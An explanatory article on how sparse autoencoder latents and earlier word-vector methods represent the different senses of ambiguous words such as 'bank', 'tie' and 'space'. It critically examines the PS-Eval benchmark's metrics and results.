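# How Sparse Autoencoder Features Represent the Senses of a Word

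## Word senses, model activations and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts a person can name. Some parts respond to a word in only one of its meanings. For example, a part may respond to "space" in a sentence about astronauts but hardly at all to "space" as the gap between two teeth. Researchers collect the parts that respond to a given word and plot them in two or three dimensions, and the plot tends to look like a map of the word's meanings. How well it maps those meanings depends on what each point stands for, and working that out requires knowing how a language model stores information about a word and how the autoencoder takes that information apart.

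### Ambiguous words and ambiguous neurons

Linguists call a word polysemous when it has several related senses, as "mouth" does for rivers and animals. They distinguish this from homonymy, where unrelated meanings share a form. The standard example is "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the edge of a river. The survey *Polysemy* makes the same distinction. Work on sparse autoencoders mostly ignores it and calls any word with more than one sense polysemous. For example, *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) counts "ball" as polysemous, although the dance and the thing one throws are unrelated.

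Psychologists disagree about whether people store a word's senses as separate entries. Some propose a list of discrete senses, and others a continuous space in which a word's meaning shifts with its context. Trott and Bergen (2023) ran two behavioural experiments, analysed the results with neural language models, and found that a hybrid account with both distinct senses and a continuous space fit best. If they are right, a map of a word's uses should show clusters with some uses falling between them.

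The uses of some words, such as "how", differ more in grammar than in meaning, as in "how to fix it" and "how tall he is". A dictionary can list these uses separately, but they don't name different things the way the two senses of "bank" do. A plot of "how" may therefore separate its uses by grammatical construction, and a reader who expects senses will misread it.

"Polysemantic" describes a unit inside a network that responds to several unrelated things, while "polysemous" describes a word with several senses. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which are unrelated kinds of text rather than senses of one word. A word with two meanings can have a separate monosemantic unit for each.

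### How context reaches a word

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many of these studies use, has 12 layers, and each activation has 768 entries. At the input, every "bank" gets the same vector, apart from information about its position. In each layer, the attention part adds information from other tokens, and then a block called the MLP transforms the result and adds its output. The running total is called the residual stream. After a few layers, the "bank" in "she paid the cheque into the bank" has a different vector from the "bank" in "they fished from the bank". Jumbly Grindrod, of the University of Reading, argues that we can derive a whole theory of context and word meaning from this architecture, with consequences for how philosophers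 should treat polysemy.

GPT-style models pass information only from left to right, so in "the bank of the river" the activation at "bank" cannot reflect "river". Some occurrences of a word may look misplaced on a map because the word that reveals their sense comes later.

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the layer at which GPT-2 small begins to distinguish a word's senses. They gave the model pairs of sentences that use one word in different meanings and measured, at each layer, how often the most active SAE unit differed between the two. This share began to rise at about the sixth layer. Within the fourth layer, which they examined part by part, it was highest in the output of attention, as expected if attention brings in context. But the measure is easy to inflate, because an autoencoder that fired at random reached the measure's upper bound. Reconstruction also got worse in the deeper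 layers, so some of the rise could come from noisier autoencoders.

### More features than dimensions

Most work on these vectors assumes some version of the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as its being in English. The hypothesis holds that each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of all features present, each multiplied by its strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trace the idea to older word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". (A feature may also need a plane instead of a single direction, as the days of the week seem to.)

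A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that writes about everything presumably needs many more features than that. If features outnumber neurons, they cannot have one neuron each. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and two dimensions. But a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles, and a network can place its features along those. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. They demonstrated it in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time (80% sparsity), it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it stored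 all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Packing more features than dimensions into an activation causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers as its neighbour at a strength of about 0.31. This is tolerable as long as few features are active together. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove bounds on the number of dimensions needed. They distinguish linear representation (the activation is a weighted sum of directions) from linear accessibility (a single weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers a feature's strength). If at most k of m features are active at once and any readout method is allowed, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions suffice. If the readout has to be linear, roughly k² log m suffice, and the lower bound they prove is nearly as high.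 With a linear readout, m can therefore still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of k instead of in proportion to k.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) is right to distinguish it from polysemanticity. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and some neurons can still be monosemantic when it does. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks. The argument for superposition in large models is mostly that it is hard to see how they could work without it.

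### What the autoencoder computes

If an activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a large unknown set, one can try to learn the set from examples. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into a vector:

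$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each entry of f(x) belongs to one latent, the basic unit of the autoencoder. The column d_i of the decoder matrix is that latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The number of latents is the dictionary width, which in *Gemma Scope* runs from about 16,000 to about a million. Training minimises

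$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

where the first term punishes poor reconstruction, S punishes having many latents active, and λ sets the balance. The average number of latents active on a token is the L0.

The function σ decides which latents stay on, and three versions are common:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and needs a penalty on the sum of the latent values (the L1 penalty) to become sparse.
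- TopK keeps the K largest values and zeroes the others, so S can go.
- JumpReLU zeroes whatever falls below a threshold learned for each latent and leaves the rest unchanged.

The L1 penalty pulls every positive latent value towards zero, including the ones that should be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason for using TopK. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that a network could also lower the penalty without changing its output, by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the decoder directions to match. Trainers usually prevent this by holding every decoder direction to length 1. Each direction then specifies only an orientation, with the amount given entirely by the latent value, which is convenient for anyone drawing a map.

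An autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A map drawn from the latents will also leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to capture.

Many papers call the latents "features". DeepMind's *'Feature' is overloaded terminology* objects that the word then refers to a property of the text, the model's representation of that property, and an element of the SAE's dictionary. It proposes "latent" for the last, which leaves open whether latents match features. They may not match. In *MetaSAEs* (2026), one autoencoder had a single latent for two uses of "too", the excessive ("it was too hot") and the additive ("me too"). A second autoencoder, trained with an added penalty, had a latent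 for each. That the first autoencoder merged the two uses doesn't establish that the language model does too. The second autoencoder's separation is also less clear than having two latents suggests, since the written description of the additive latent scored only 0.174, against 0.681 for the excessive one.

### Three sets of points

A picture of the latents for a word can show any of three things, and captions do not always make clear which.

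A plot of decoder directions has one point per latent and contains no sentences. A latent that fires once in a million tokens gets the same single point as one that fires on every page. The plot also omits the encoder's separate weights for detecting each latent. Garg and colleagues show that the vectors that represent features and the vectors that detect them can be arranged quite differently.

A point can represent the latent activations for one occurrence of the word. Each latent has its own axis, and the point's coordinate on that axis is the latent's activation on that token.

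It can instead show reconstructed vectors, one per occurrence, which the researcher gets by running those lists through the decoder. If the researcher decodes only the latents chosen for the word, the points show only those latents' contribution to the activation.

### "Bank" on one line

The usual way to flatten such points is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average of all the points, then finds the direction along which they vary most. Each later direction is the one along which they vary most while at right angles to all the earlier ones. The plot uses only the first two or three directions.

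An autoencoder might have three latents that matter for "bank". The first fires for finance, the second for rivers, and the third for the word itself, whatever it means. A sentence about a cheque gives activations of (3, 0, 1), one about fishing gives (0, 3, 1), and "they met at the bank" gives (1.5, 1.5, 1). Subtracting the average, (1.5, 1.5, 1), leaves (1.5, −1.5, 0), (−1.5, 1.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0). All the variation lies along the first principal component, (1, −1, 0)/√2, which is finance minus river. The three occurrences fall at +2.12, −2.12 and 0 on this component.

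The resulting map of "bank" has money at one end, water at the other and the ambiguous sentence in the middle, as expected. It does not show the word latent, because that latent was equally active in all three sentences and subtracting the average removed it. A plot of decoder directions would show the word latent as a third point, as prominent as the other two.

A score in the middle of the component is also ambiguous. An occurrence on which neither sense latent fires, (0, 0, 1), scores 0, the same as the sentence with both latents half active. A second component could separate the two cases if the analysis included enough occurrences where neither latent fires. The component's sign is arbitrary.

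### Why the distances disagree

So far the decoder directions have played no part. They enter once the points are reconstructed vectors. Write Δ_i for the difference between two occurrences in latent i, and θ_ij for the angle between two decoder directions of length 1. The squared distance between the reconstructions is then

$$\|\hat{x}-\hat{x}'\|^2 = \sum_i \Delta_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\Delta_i\,\Delta_j\cos\theta_{ij}$$

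The first sum is the squared distance between the latent lists. The second is zero when all the directions are at right angles, and in a dictionary with far more latents than dimensions they cannot all be. For the cheque and the fishing trip, the effect of a cosine of 0.5 between the finance and river directions is considerable:

| Distance between finance and river | Directions at right angles | Cosine of 0.5 |
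|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Latent lists | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Reconstructed vectors | 4.24 | 3.00 |

On the first component, the reconstructed sentences now sit at plus and minus 1.5 instead of 2.12, which only shrinks the picture. With more latents, the choice between latent lists and reconstructions can change which occurrences are neighbours. Suppose a wider autoencoder has split the finance latent, so that one occurrence of "bank" activates a savings latent at 3 and another activates a loans latent at 3, and the two latents' directions have a cosine of 0.9. These occurrences are 4.24 apart as latent lists, as far as either is from the river occurrence, but only 1.34 apart as reconstructions.

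*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that decoding a sufficiently sparse list of latents never shrinks its length below a fixed fraction γ of the original. The distance between two latent lists is then at most 1/γ times the distance between their reconstructions, which limits how different the latents can be when the reconstructions are similar. This limit is rather loose, because the savings and loans latents already require γ to be 0.32 or lower. Ordinary SAE training also does not enforce the assumption.

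Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that stretching the activation space along an axis, and adjusting the encoder and decoder to match, changes the distances between reconstructed vectors and the angles between decoder directions without changing any latent value. PCA depends on these distances because it ranks directions by how much the points vary along them, so its picture of the reconstructions can change even when the latent values don't.

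Minegishi and colleagues compared two of these spaces on real sentences. For pairs that use one word in different meanings, they computed the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for GPT-2's own activations and for the latent lists. The activations were close together and the lists much further apart, which they take as evidence that the autoencoder disentangles the meanings. Part of the gap may arise because activations share a large common offset, which the autoencoder stores in the decoder bias b_dec and leaves out of the latent list. Cosine distance, unlike PCA, is measured from the origin, so anything two vectors share brings them closer. In the "bank" example, the cosine between the cheque and the fishing trip is 0.1, but it would be 0.8 if the word latent were 6 instead of 1. Subtracting the average activation before taking the cosine would show how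 much of the difference remains.

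## "Tie": word senses as sums of vectors, before sparse autoencoders

Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe give every word in the vocabulary a single vector, based on which words occur near it in a large body of text. These vectors are static, meaning they ignore context, so "tie" has the same vector in a report of a drawn match as in a catalogue of menswear. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) found a way to recover a word's separate meanings from its static vector, which was usually thought to blend them too much to capture polysemy. Their method is close to what a sparse autoencoder does.

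### A weighted sum

Arora and colleagues treat "tie" as several unrelated words that happen to share a spelling: an article of clothing, a drawn match and a physical act. If each had its own vector, they claim, the vector for "tie" would be close to a weighted sum:

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie}_1} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie}_2} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie}_3}$$

Nobody can observe the vectors on the right, because ordinary text doesn't mark which sense of "tie" is meant. So they made artificial ambiguous words. They picked two words at random, counted every occurrence of either as an occurrence of one new word, and computed a vector for the new word while leaving the rest of the vocabulary unchanged. The new vector lay almost in the plane of the two original vectors. The cosine of the angle between the new vector and that plane averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.02.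 For a random vector in their 300-dimensional space, it would be about 0.08.

The weights depend on r, the ratio of the more common word's frequency to the rarer word's. The more common word's weight stayed near 1, and the rarer word's weight was roughly 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r. A sense ten times rarer than the main one would have a weight of about 0.5, and a sense a hundred times rarer would have a weight of about 0. Individual pairs varied widely around this line (the correlation was 0.67).

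The logarithm comes from how these vectors are trained. Training makes the inner product of two word vectors approximate their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict:

$$v_\chi \cdot v_w \approx \text{PMI}(\chi, w) = \log \frac{\Pr(\chi, w)}{\Pr(\chi)\,\Pr(w)}$$

Suppose the word χ co-occurs only with the rarer of the two merged words, and let r be the ratio of the more common word's frequency to the rarer one's. Merging leaves the joint count with χ unchanged, but the merged word is 1 + r times as common as the rarer word was, so the PMI drops by log(1 + r). For a word that co-occurs only with the more common word, the PMI drops by just log(1 + 1/r). At r = 10 the drops are 2.4 and 0.1, so the merged vector shrinks more along the rarer word's direction.

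*xSense* (Chang, Chi and colleagues, 2018) summarises a different rule from the journal version of Arora and colleagues (2018), in which each sense vector is weighted in proportion to the sense's frequency in the corpus. Both rules give rarer senses less weight, but this one reduces it more steeply. A sense ten times rarer than the main one would have a tenth of its weight instead of half.

Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, used Wikipedia links to label nouns with 34 broad classes, so that "apple" is both a food and an organisation. They then trained classifiers to recover a word's classes from its vector. The classifiers recovered frequent senses well and rare ones poorly. They also trained a separate vector for each sense and added these up in two ways. The scores below are for 300-dimensional vectors and the best of three classifiers. They are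 F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted classes that are correct) with recall (the share of correct classes that are predicted).

| Vector for the word | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sum of sense vectors, equal weights | 0.832 |
| Ordinary trained vector | 0.787 |
| Sum of sense vectors, weighted by frequency | 0.752 |
| Random guessing | 0.273 |

The equal-weight sum does best, so a single vector can evidently hold several senses. Rare senses are harder to recover because their weight is small. The trained vector also beats the frequency-weighted sum, which we would expect if it gives rare senses more than proportional weight, although trained and summed vectors may differ in other ways.

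The merged-word experiment is less informative about "tie", because two words picked at random are unrelated, like the two meanings of "bank", while some senses of "tie" are related. The derivation also assumes that no other word occurs near both words, but "knot" presumably occurs near "tie" both when it means the garment and when it means the act of tying it. The experiment therefore supports treating a word's vector as a sum of its sense vectors for homonyms, but extending this to related senses takes an extra assumption.

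### Recovering the parts

Even if the formula is right, it doesn't identify the senses, because one can write any vector as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues address this by requiring words to share components. If "tie" has a clothing component, it should be the same one that "trousers" and "blouse" have.

They think of a text as drifting from topic to topic, with each topic a direction c in the space of word vectors. The probability that topic c produces the word w is proportional to exp(c · v_w), so a topic favours the words whose vectors point its way. They call a topic in this sense a discourse, and the procedure looks for a limited stock of "discourse atoms" from which to build the whole vocabulary:

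1. Take the vectors of about 60,000 words, trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.
2. Look for about 2,000 directions A_j of length 1, such that each word vector is close to a sum of at most five of them:

$$v_w = \sum_{j} \alpha_{w,j} A_j + \eta_w$$

3. Alternate between choosing the coefficients α for fixed atoms and improving the atoms, so as to reduce the total squared length of the errors η.
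4. Discard about 100 atoms that have no close words or that a great many words use.
5. Interpret each remaining atom by the words whose vectors lie nearest to it.

This is sparse coding, a technique that researchers in neuroscience and image processing already used. With 60,000 words using five atoms each and 2,000 atoms in total, the average atom appears in about 150 words, which keeps it from fitting the quirks of any one word. Arora and colleagues settled on 2,000 atoms by running the procedure repeatedly from random starting points. Most atoms from one run closely matched an atom from another, and merging the atoms from two runs and removing duplicates left about as many as a single run produced.

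For "tie" the procedure found these five atoms:

| Nearest words | Apparent topic |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt, sleeved, pants | clothing |
| season, teams, winning, league, finished, championship | competitive sport |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching, scoreless, replay | drawn matches |
| wires, cables, wiring, electrical, wire, cable | wiring |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto, baritone, coloratura | opera |

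The opera atom for "tie" is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues warn that the last atom or two often are. Two atoms concern sport, and none concerns the physical act of tying, unless the wiring atom counts. For "spring", three of the five atoms concern the season (months, flowers and weather), one concerns car suspension, one concerns creeks, and none concerns leaping. The atoms therefore don't match a word's senses one to one. They represent topics, and the limit of five applies to every word, even one with a single meaning. Arora and colleagues accept this, since they equate a sense with the words that tend to surround it. By that standard, "paint" may have two different senses in "paint the wall" and "paint a mural".

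The limit of five atoms per word can also cause a rare sense to be lost. An atom at right angles to the others reduces the squared error by the square of its coefficient. A sense with a coefficient of 0.1 reduces it by only 0.01, so an atom that happens to match noise with a coefficient of 0.2, which reduces it by 0.04, will be chosen instead.

### The police lineup

To test the atoms, Arora and colleagues assembled 200 polysemous words with 704 senses from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary database. College students described each sense with eight related words. For the tool sense of "axe", these included "handle", "harvest", "split" and "battle". In the test, which they call a police lineup, the algorithm is given a word and 20 of these descriptions. It has to pick out the ones that describe senses of that word from those that describe senses of other words.

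The algorithm collects the atoms for the word and its inflected forms ("ties", "tied"), then takes as candidates the two descriptions that score best with each atom. In the journal version of the paper, it reached 65% precision and 75% recall when it returned four answers per word, compared with about 18% and 20% for guessing. The words have 3.5 senses on average, so precision with four answers per word cannot exceed 88%. Graduate students in science and engineering took the same test, and the algorithm did about as well as the non-native speakers among them who had used English for seven to ten years.

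The comparison makes the atoms look somewhat better than they are. The distractors are random senses of other words, so a player only has to see that "tie" goes with shirts and not with axes, and never has to tell two closely related senses apart. In the 2016 version of the paper, the algorithm also scores each description on how well it matches the word's whole vector. Running the test with that term alone would show how much the atoms add.

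### From word vectors to activations

Chang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word2vec vectors. They pointed out that its latent values correspond to the coefficients in sparse coding, and the columns of its decoder matrix correspond to the atoms. Sparse coding searches for the best coefficients for each vector separately, while an encoder computes them in one step. To decide which sense a sentence uses, their method, *xSense*, takes the word's five strongest latents and weights them by how well they match the other words in the sentence. It needs those other words because a word2vec vector is the same in every sentence.

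In a transformer, a word's activation already includes information about its context. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied sparse coding to BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions. They learned one dictionary for all its layers and allowed only positive coefficients. At the input, dictionary direction 30 responded to all uses of the word "left" alike. By the second layer, most of the examples that activated it most strongly used "left" in the sense of leaving, and in the fourth, according to Yun and colleagues, all of them did.

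Yun and colleagues checked this on the Brown corpus, a collection of texts in which annotators have marked every word's part of speech. Using only direction 30's activation in the fourth layer, a simple classifier distinguished the verb "left" from other uses of the word with an F1 of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. This is a remarkable result for a single number, but the test separates "he left" from "the left hand" and does not measure whether the direction distinguishes different senses of the verb. The strongest examples in the fourth layer include a man who left everything to his son in a will and a government that left thousands unemployed, and neither fits the label "leaving, exiting". Similarly, the direction labelled as the personal name "Park" also responds to Central Park and to theme parks. Yun and colleagues wrote these labels by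 hand, and the labels are narrower than the lists of examples they describe.

### "Die" on a map

Coenen, Reif and colleagues had already mapped word senses without a dictionary in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019). Their tool finds 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word and collects BERT's activation at that word in each. It then reduces the 1,000 points to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close. Unlike PCA, UMAP may stretch or squeeze the larger distances. The points for "die" formed three well-separated clusters, which matched three of the word's meanings. Within one cluster, the sentences were ordered roughly by how many people died.

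UMAP can exaggerate gaps, so the clusters had to be tested in the original space. Coenen and colleagues averaged the activations for each sense in a labelled corpus and assigned each new occurrence to the nearest average. This gave an F1 of 71.1, against 64.8 for always guessing the word's most common sense, so the senses of most words are evidently not as clearly separated as those of "die". *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021) cites another study that did well with a similar method, which gave each occurrence the most common sense among its nearest neighbours.

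They also looked for a smaller subspace that holds the sense information. A projection trained to bring uses of the same sense together scored 71.2 with 128 dimensions, about the same as the full 768 (71.3). A random projection to 128 dimensions scored 69.6, so most of the information survives almost any projection of that size. With 16 dimensions, the trained projection scored 65.3, barely better than always guessing the most common sense. This suggests that two-dimensional maps may lose much of the sense information, but the evidence is limited because this projection had to work for every word at once, while a map only has to work for one.

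A further experiment used "and" to join two sentences that use a word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone". BERT's final activation at the word was closer to the wrong sense's average 2.43% of the time in single sentences and 8.23% of the time in joined ones. Adding a random sentence had no such effect, so the other sense seems to cause the shift.

### One sense at a time

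The weighted sum describes a static vector, which is the same in every sentence where the word appears, so its coefficients can serve as a rough list of the word's senses. An activation comes from a single sentence and should mostly represent the sense used there. In "she wore a silk tie", for example, a clothing latent should fire and a latent for drawn matches should not. To list a word's senses from latents, researchers therefore have to collect the latents active across many occurrences and decide which of them concern the word's meaning.

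*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the vectors that BERT, GPT-2 and an older model called ELMo give to the same word in different contexts. On average, a single fixed direction explained less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors, after Ethayarajh subtracted what one direction explains for random words. The words that varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which are hardly polysemous, so a wide spread in a word's vectors doesn't show that it has many senses. He also found that the vectors of two random words in GPT-2 have an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, so a shared offset probably accounts for part of the closeness that Minegishi and colleagues measured between activations.

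In a static vector, a small coefficient for the clothing sense reflects how rarely the corpus uses "tie" for clothing. An SAE latent's value instead depends on the sentence, so a rare sense can activate its latent strongly whenever it occurs. Rarity still matters when the SAE is trained, because a rare sense adds little to the loss and may never get a latent. Yun and colleagues weighted their training so that rare words counted as much as common ones, but this doesn't help with a rare sense of a common word.

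The sum of senses does still hold at a transformer's input, before any context has reached the word. The residual stream carries the input vector upwards, and traces of the unused senses may persist in later layers. It also holds, exactly, for averages. One can make a static vector by averaging a word's activations over many sentences, a method that *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) describes. If a share p of the occurrences are about sport and the rest about clothing, the average is

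$$\bar{x} = p\,\bar{x}_{\text{sport}} + (1-p)\,\bar{x}_{\text{clothing}}$$

The centre of a PCA map is this average, the static mixture. In the "bank" example, the ambiguous sentence fell at the centre because the two senses were equally common. If nine in ten uses of "tie" are about sport, the centre is only a tenth of the way from the middle of the sport cluster to the middle of the clothing cluster, and a point near it is probably an ordinary sporting use.

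## "Space": whether the strongest latent changes with the sense

If a word's activation mostly represents its sense in the sentence, then "space" should activate different latents in a sentence about astronauts than in one about teeth. Minegishi and colleagues based a benchmark called PS-Eval (Poly-Semantic Evaluation) on this expectation. It uses only the strongest latent in each sentence, so the test is simple to run but rather hard to interpret.

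### Sentence pairs from Word-in-Context

The sentences come from Word-in-Context, a dataset that *WiC* (2018) introduced. Each item has two sentences that share a noun or verb, and a label for whether the word has the same meaning in both. The sentences are usage examples from WordNet, VerbNet (a database of verbs) and Wiktionary. *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019) explains that the labels are assigned automatically, based on whether the dictionaries list the two examples under the same sense. The dataset leaves out senses that WordNet treats as close relatives, but some distinctions are still subtle. For example, it counts "stream of consciousness" and "two streams of development" as different senses of "stream".

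Minegishi and colleagues kept pairs whose shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small, which left 1,112 pairs, half with the same sense and half with different senses. One different-sense pair contains astronauts walking in outer space and "the space between his teeth". A same-sense pair contains "the space between his teeth" and an open space in the jungle.

The prompt repeats the target word after the sentence, and the activation is read at the repetition. Because the repeated "space" comes after "between his teeth", its activation can reflect those words. But every prompt has the same wording around the repeated word, and that wording may also activate latents.

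### Two rates behind every score

For each pair, they check whether the latent with the highest value is the same in both sentences. They count "same sense, same latent" as a true positive and "different sense, different latent" as a true negative. Because the two kinds of pair are equally common, all their scores follow from two rates. Write r for the share of same-sense pairs that have the same strongest latent, and q for the share of different-sense pairs that do. Then

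$$\text{recall} = r, \qquad \text{specificity} = 1 - q, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{r}{r+q}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + r - q}{2}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + q}$$

An ideal autoencoder has r = 1 and q = 0. If the strongest latent carries no information about sense, r equals q and accuracy is 0.5, but other scores can still be high. For example, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.667 if the strongest latent never changes, and specificity is nearly 1 if the strongest latent is random.

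Minegishi and colleagues calculate what happens when latents are picked at random from 24,576. They put the chance of picking the same latent twice at about 3 in a billion, because they divide by the number of possible pairs of latents. The correct figure is 1 in 24,576, which still gives a specificity of 0.99996. Because random picks score almost perfectly on specificity, they warn against relying on it and advise reading all the scores together. For optimising a single score, they suggest accuracy or F1. Accuracy is safer, because reusing one latent raises F1. When r and q are equal, F1 climbs from 0 to 0.667 as both go from 0 to 1.

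### What the strongest latent for "space" predicts

Two sentences can have different strongest latents without either latent representing a sense. To see what the latents do represent, Minegishi and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that a writer known as nostalgebraist published in 2020. At its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results, called logits, determine how likely each token is to come next. The logit lens applies this matrix to a vector from the middle of the model, here the contribution of the strongest latent alone:

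$$\text{logits} = W_U\,(f_{\max}\,d_{\max})$$

The latent's value f_max multiplies every logit equally, so the ranking depends only on the decoder direction. These are the top seven tokens for the two senses of "space":

| Astronauts in outer space | Logit | Space between his teeth | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 1.224 | Layout | 0.894 |
| plane | 0.957 | occupied | 0.882 |
| shuttle | 0.938 | spaces | 0.853 |
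| gravity | 0.937 | vacated | 0.846 |
| craft | 0.920 | space | 0.825 |
| Engineers | 0.876 | shuttle | 0.799 |
| planes | 0.869 | occupancy | 0.798 |

The first latent is evidently about space travel. Several of its tokens can also come right after "space", as in "spaceflight", "space shuttle" and "spacecraft", which makes sense because logits predict the next token. The second latent seems to be more about rooms and floor plans than gaps between teeth, and its list also includes "shuttle".

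Their examples for the other two words are less convincing. For a sentence about a ball that emptied out before a fire alarm, the top tokens are "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine" and "park". Minegishi and colleagues mark some of these as word endings, but they take "park" to fit the sense of a social gathering. More likely, "park" completes "ballpark", just as "oons" completes "balloons" and "istics" completes "ballistics". The latent seems to respond to "ball" as the beginning of a longer word. The other "ball" sentence, about a ball rolling into a corner pocket, gives "handler" and "player". The pair counts as a success because the latents differ, although the first has no visible connection with dances. For "save", they interpret the second latent as saving data, partly because "Cache" is among its tokens, but the sentence is about keeping family photographs in a drawer.

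In a single trial, GPT-4 was also given the two lists for "space" and asked whether the hidden target word had the same meaning in both contexts. It answered that the meanings differed, but it described the first as a vehicle for travel in outer space, so it had identified the topic but not the word.

The logit lens also has limits. It skips the eight layers between a fourth-layer direction and the output. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also points out that all senses of a token share one row of the unembedding matrix, so a high logit for "bug" doesn't reveal which sense is involved. For the same reason, the token "Save", which appears in both lists for "save", doesn't reveal the sense either.

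### Width

Minegishi and colleagues trained most of their autoencoders on activations from the fourth layer of GPT-2 small. Accuracy was 0.601 when the autoencoder had 8 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. It rose to 0.667 at 64 times (about 49,000 latents), then fell to 0.658 at 128 times. They conclude that gains level off near 64 times and that there is an optimal width for practical use.

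The evidence for an optimum is weak. The drop in accuracy from 64 to 128 is about ten pairs out of 1,112, and in the sixth layer accuracy was still rising at 128, from 0.655 to 0.669. The benefit of width is clearer at the low end, since the narrowest autoencoder in the sixth layer scored 0.498, no better than guessing. Even the best of these autoencoders misclassifies about a third of the pairs.

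The default setup trains the autoencoder on Word-in-Context sentences instead of general text. Training doesn't use the labels, but it repeats a small set of short sentences many times, so the autoencoder can learn latents for individual sentences. Training on RedPajama, a general text collection, gave higher recall and lower precision at all three widths compared. Results from the default setup may therefore not carry over to autoencoders used for other purposes.

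### Activation functions

They also compared activation functions by F1, and ranked ReLU above JumpReLU and JumpReLU above TopK. They conclude that functions designed to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error don't necessarily separate meanings better. The table below gives their F1, recall (r) and L0 for the fourth layer, and the q and accuracy calculated from F1 and recall. The JumpReLU rows are for the version with a straight-through estimator, which passes gradients through the jump in the function.

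| Autoencoder | L0 | F1 | r | Implied q | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 531 | 0.762 | 90% | 47% | 0.72 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.001 | 729 | 0.667 | 99.5% | 99% | 0.50 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.0001 | 831 | 0.659 | 98% | 99% | 0.49 |
| TopK, K = 384 | 383 | 0.655 | 62% | 27% | 0.67 |
| TopK, K = 96 | at most 96 | 0.649 | 88% | 83% | 0.52 |
| TopK, K = 192 | 190 | 0.617 | 75% | 69% | 0.53 |

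ReLU ranks first on both F1 and accuracy. JumpReLU ranks second on F1 only because its strongest latent almost never changes, so it gets the score of an autoencoder whose strongest latent is always the same. Its accuracy is at chance, well below that of TopK with K = 384. Its second place on F1 therefore results from how F1 works and isn't evidence that JumpReLU distinguishes senses well.

The numbers are also not fully consistent. The implied accuracy for ReLU, 0.72, is higher than any accuracy in the width experiment, so the two sets of results presumably come from different training runs. In the sixth layer, the F1 and recall for JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.001 would require the strongest latent to stay the same in 111% of different-sense pairs, so at least one of the two scores must be wrong. A caption in the appendix says that JumpReLU beats both ReLU and TopK on F1, precision and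 recall. The caption is probably a mistake, because the surrounding text describes a comparison of widths and ReLU has the highest F1 in both layers in the tables.

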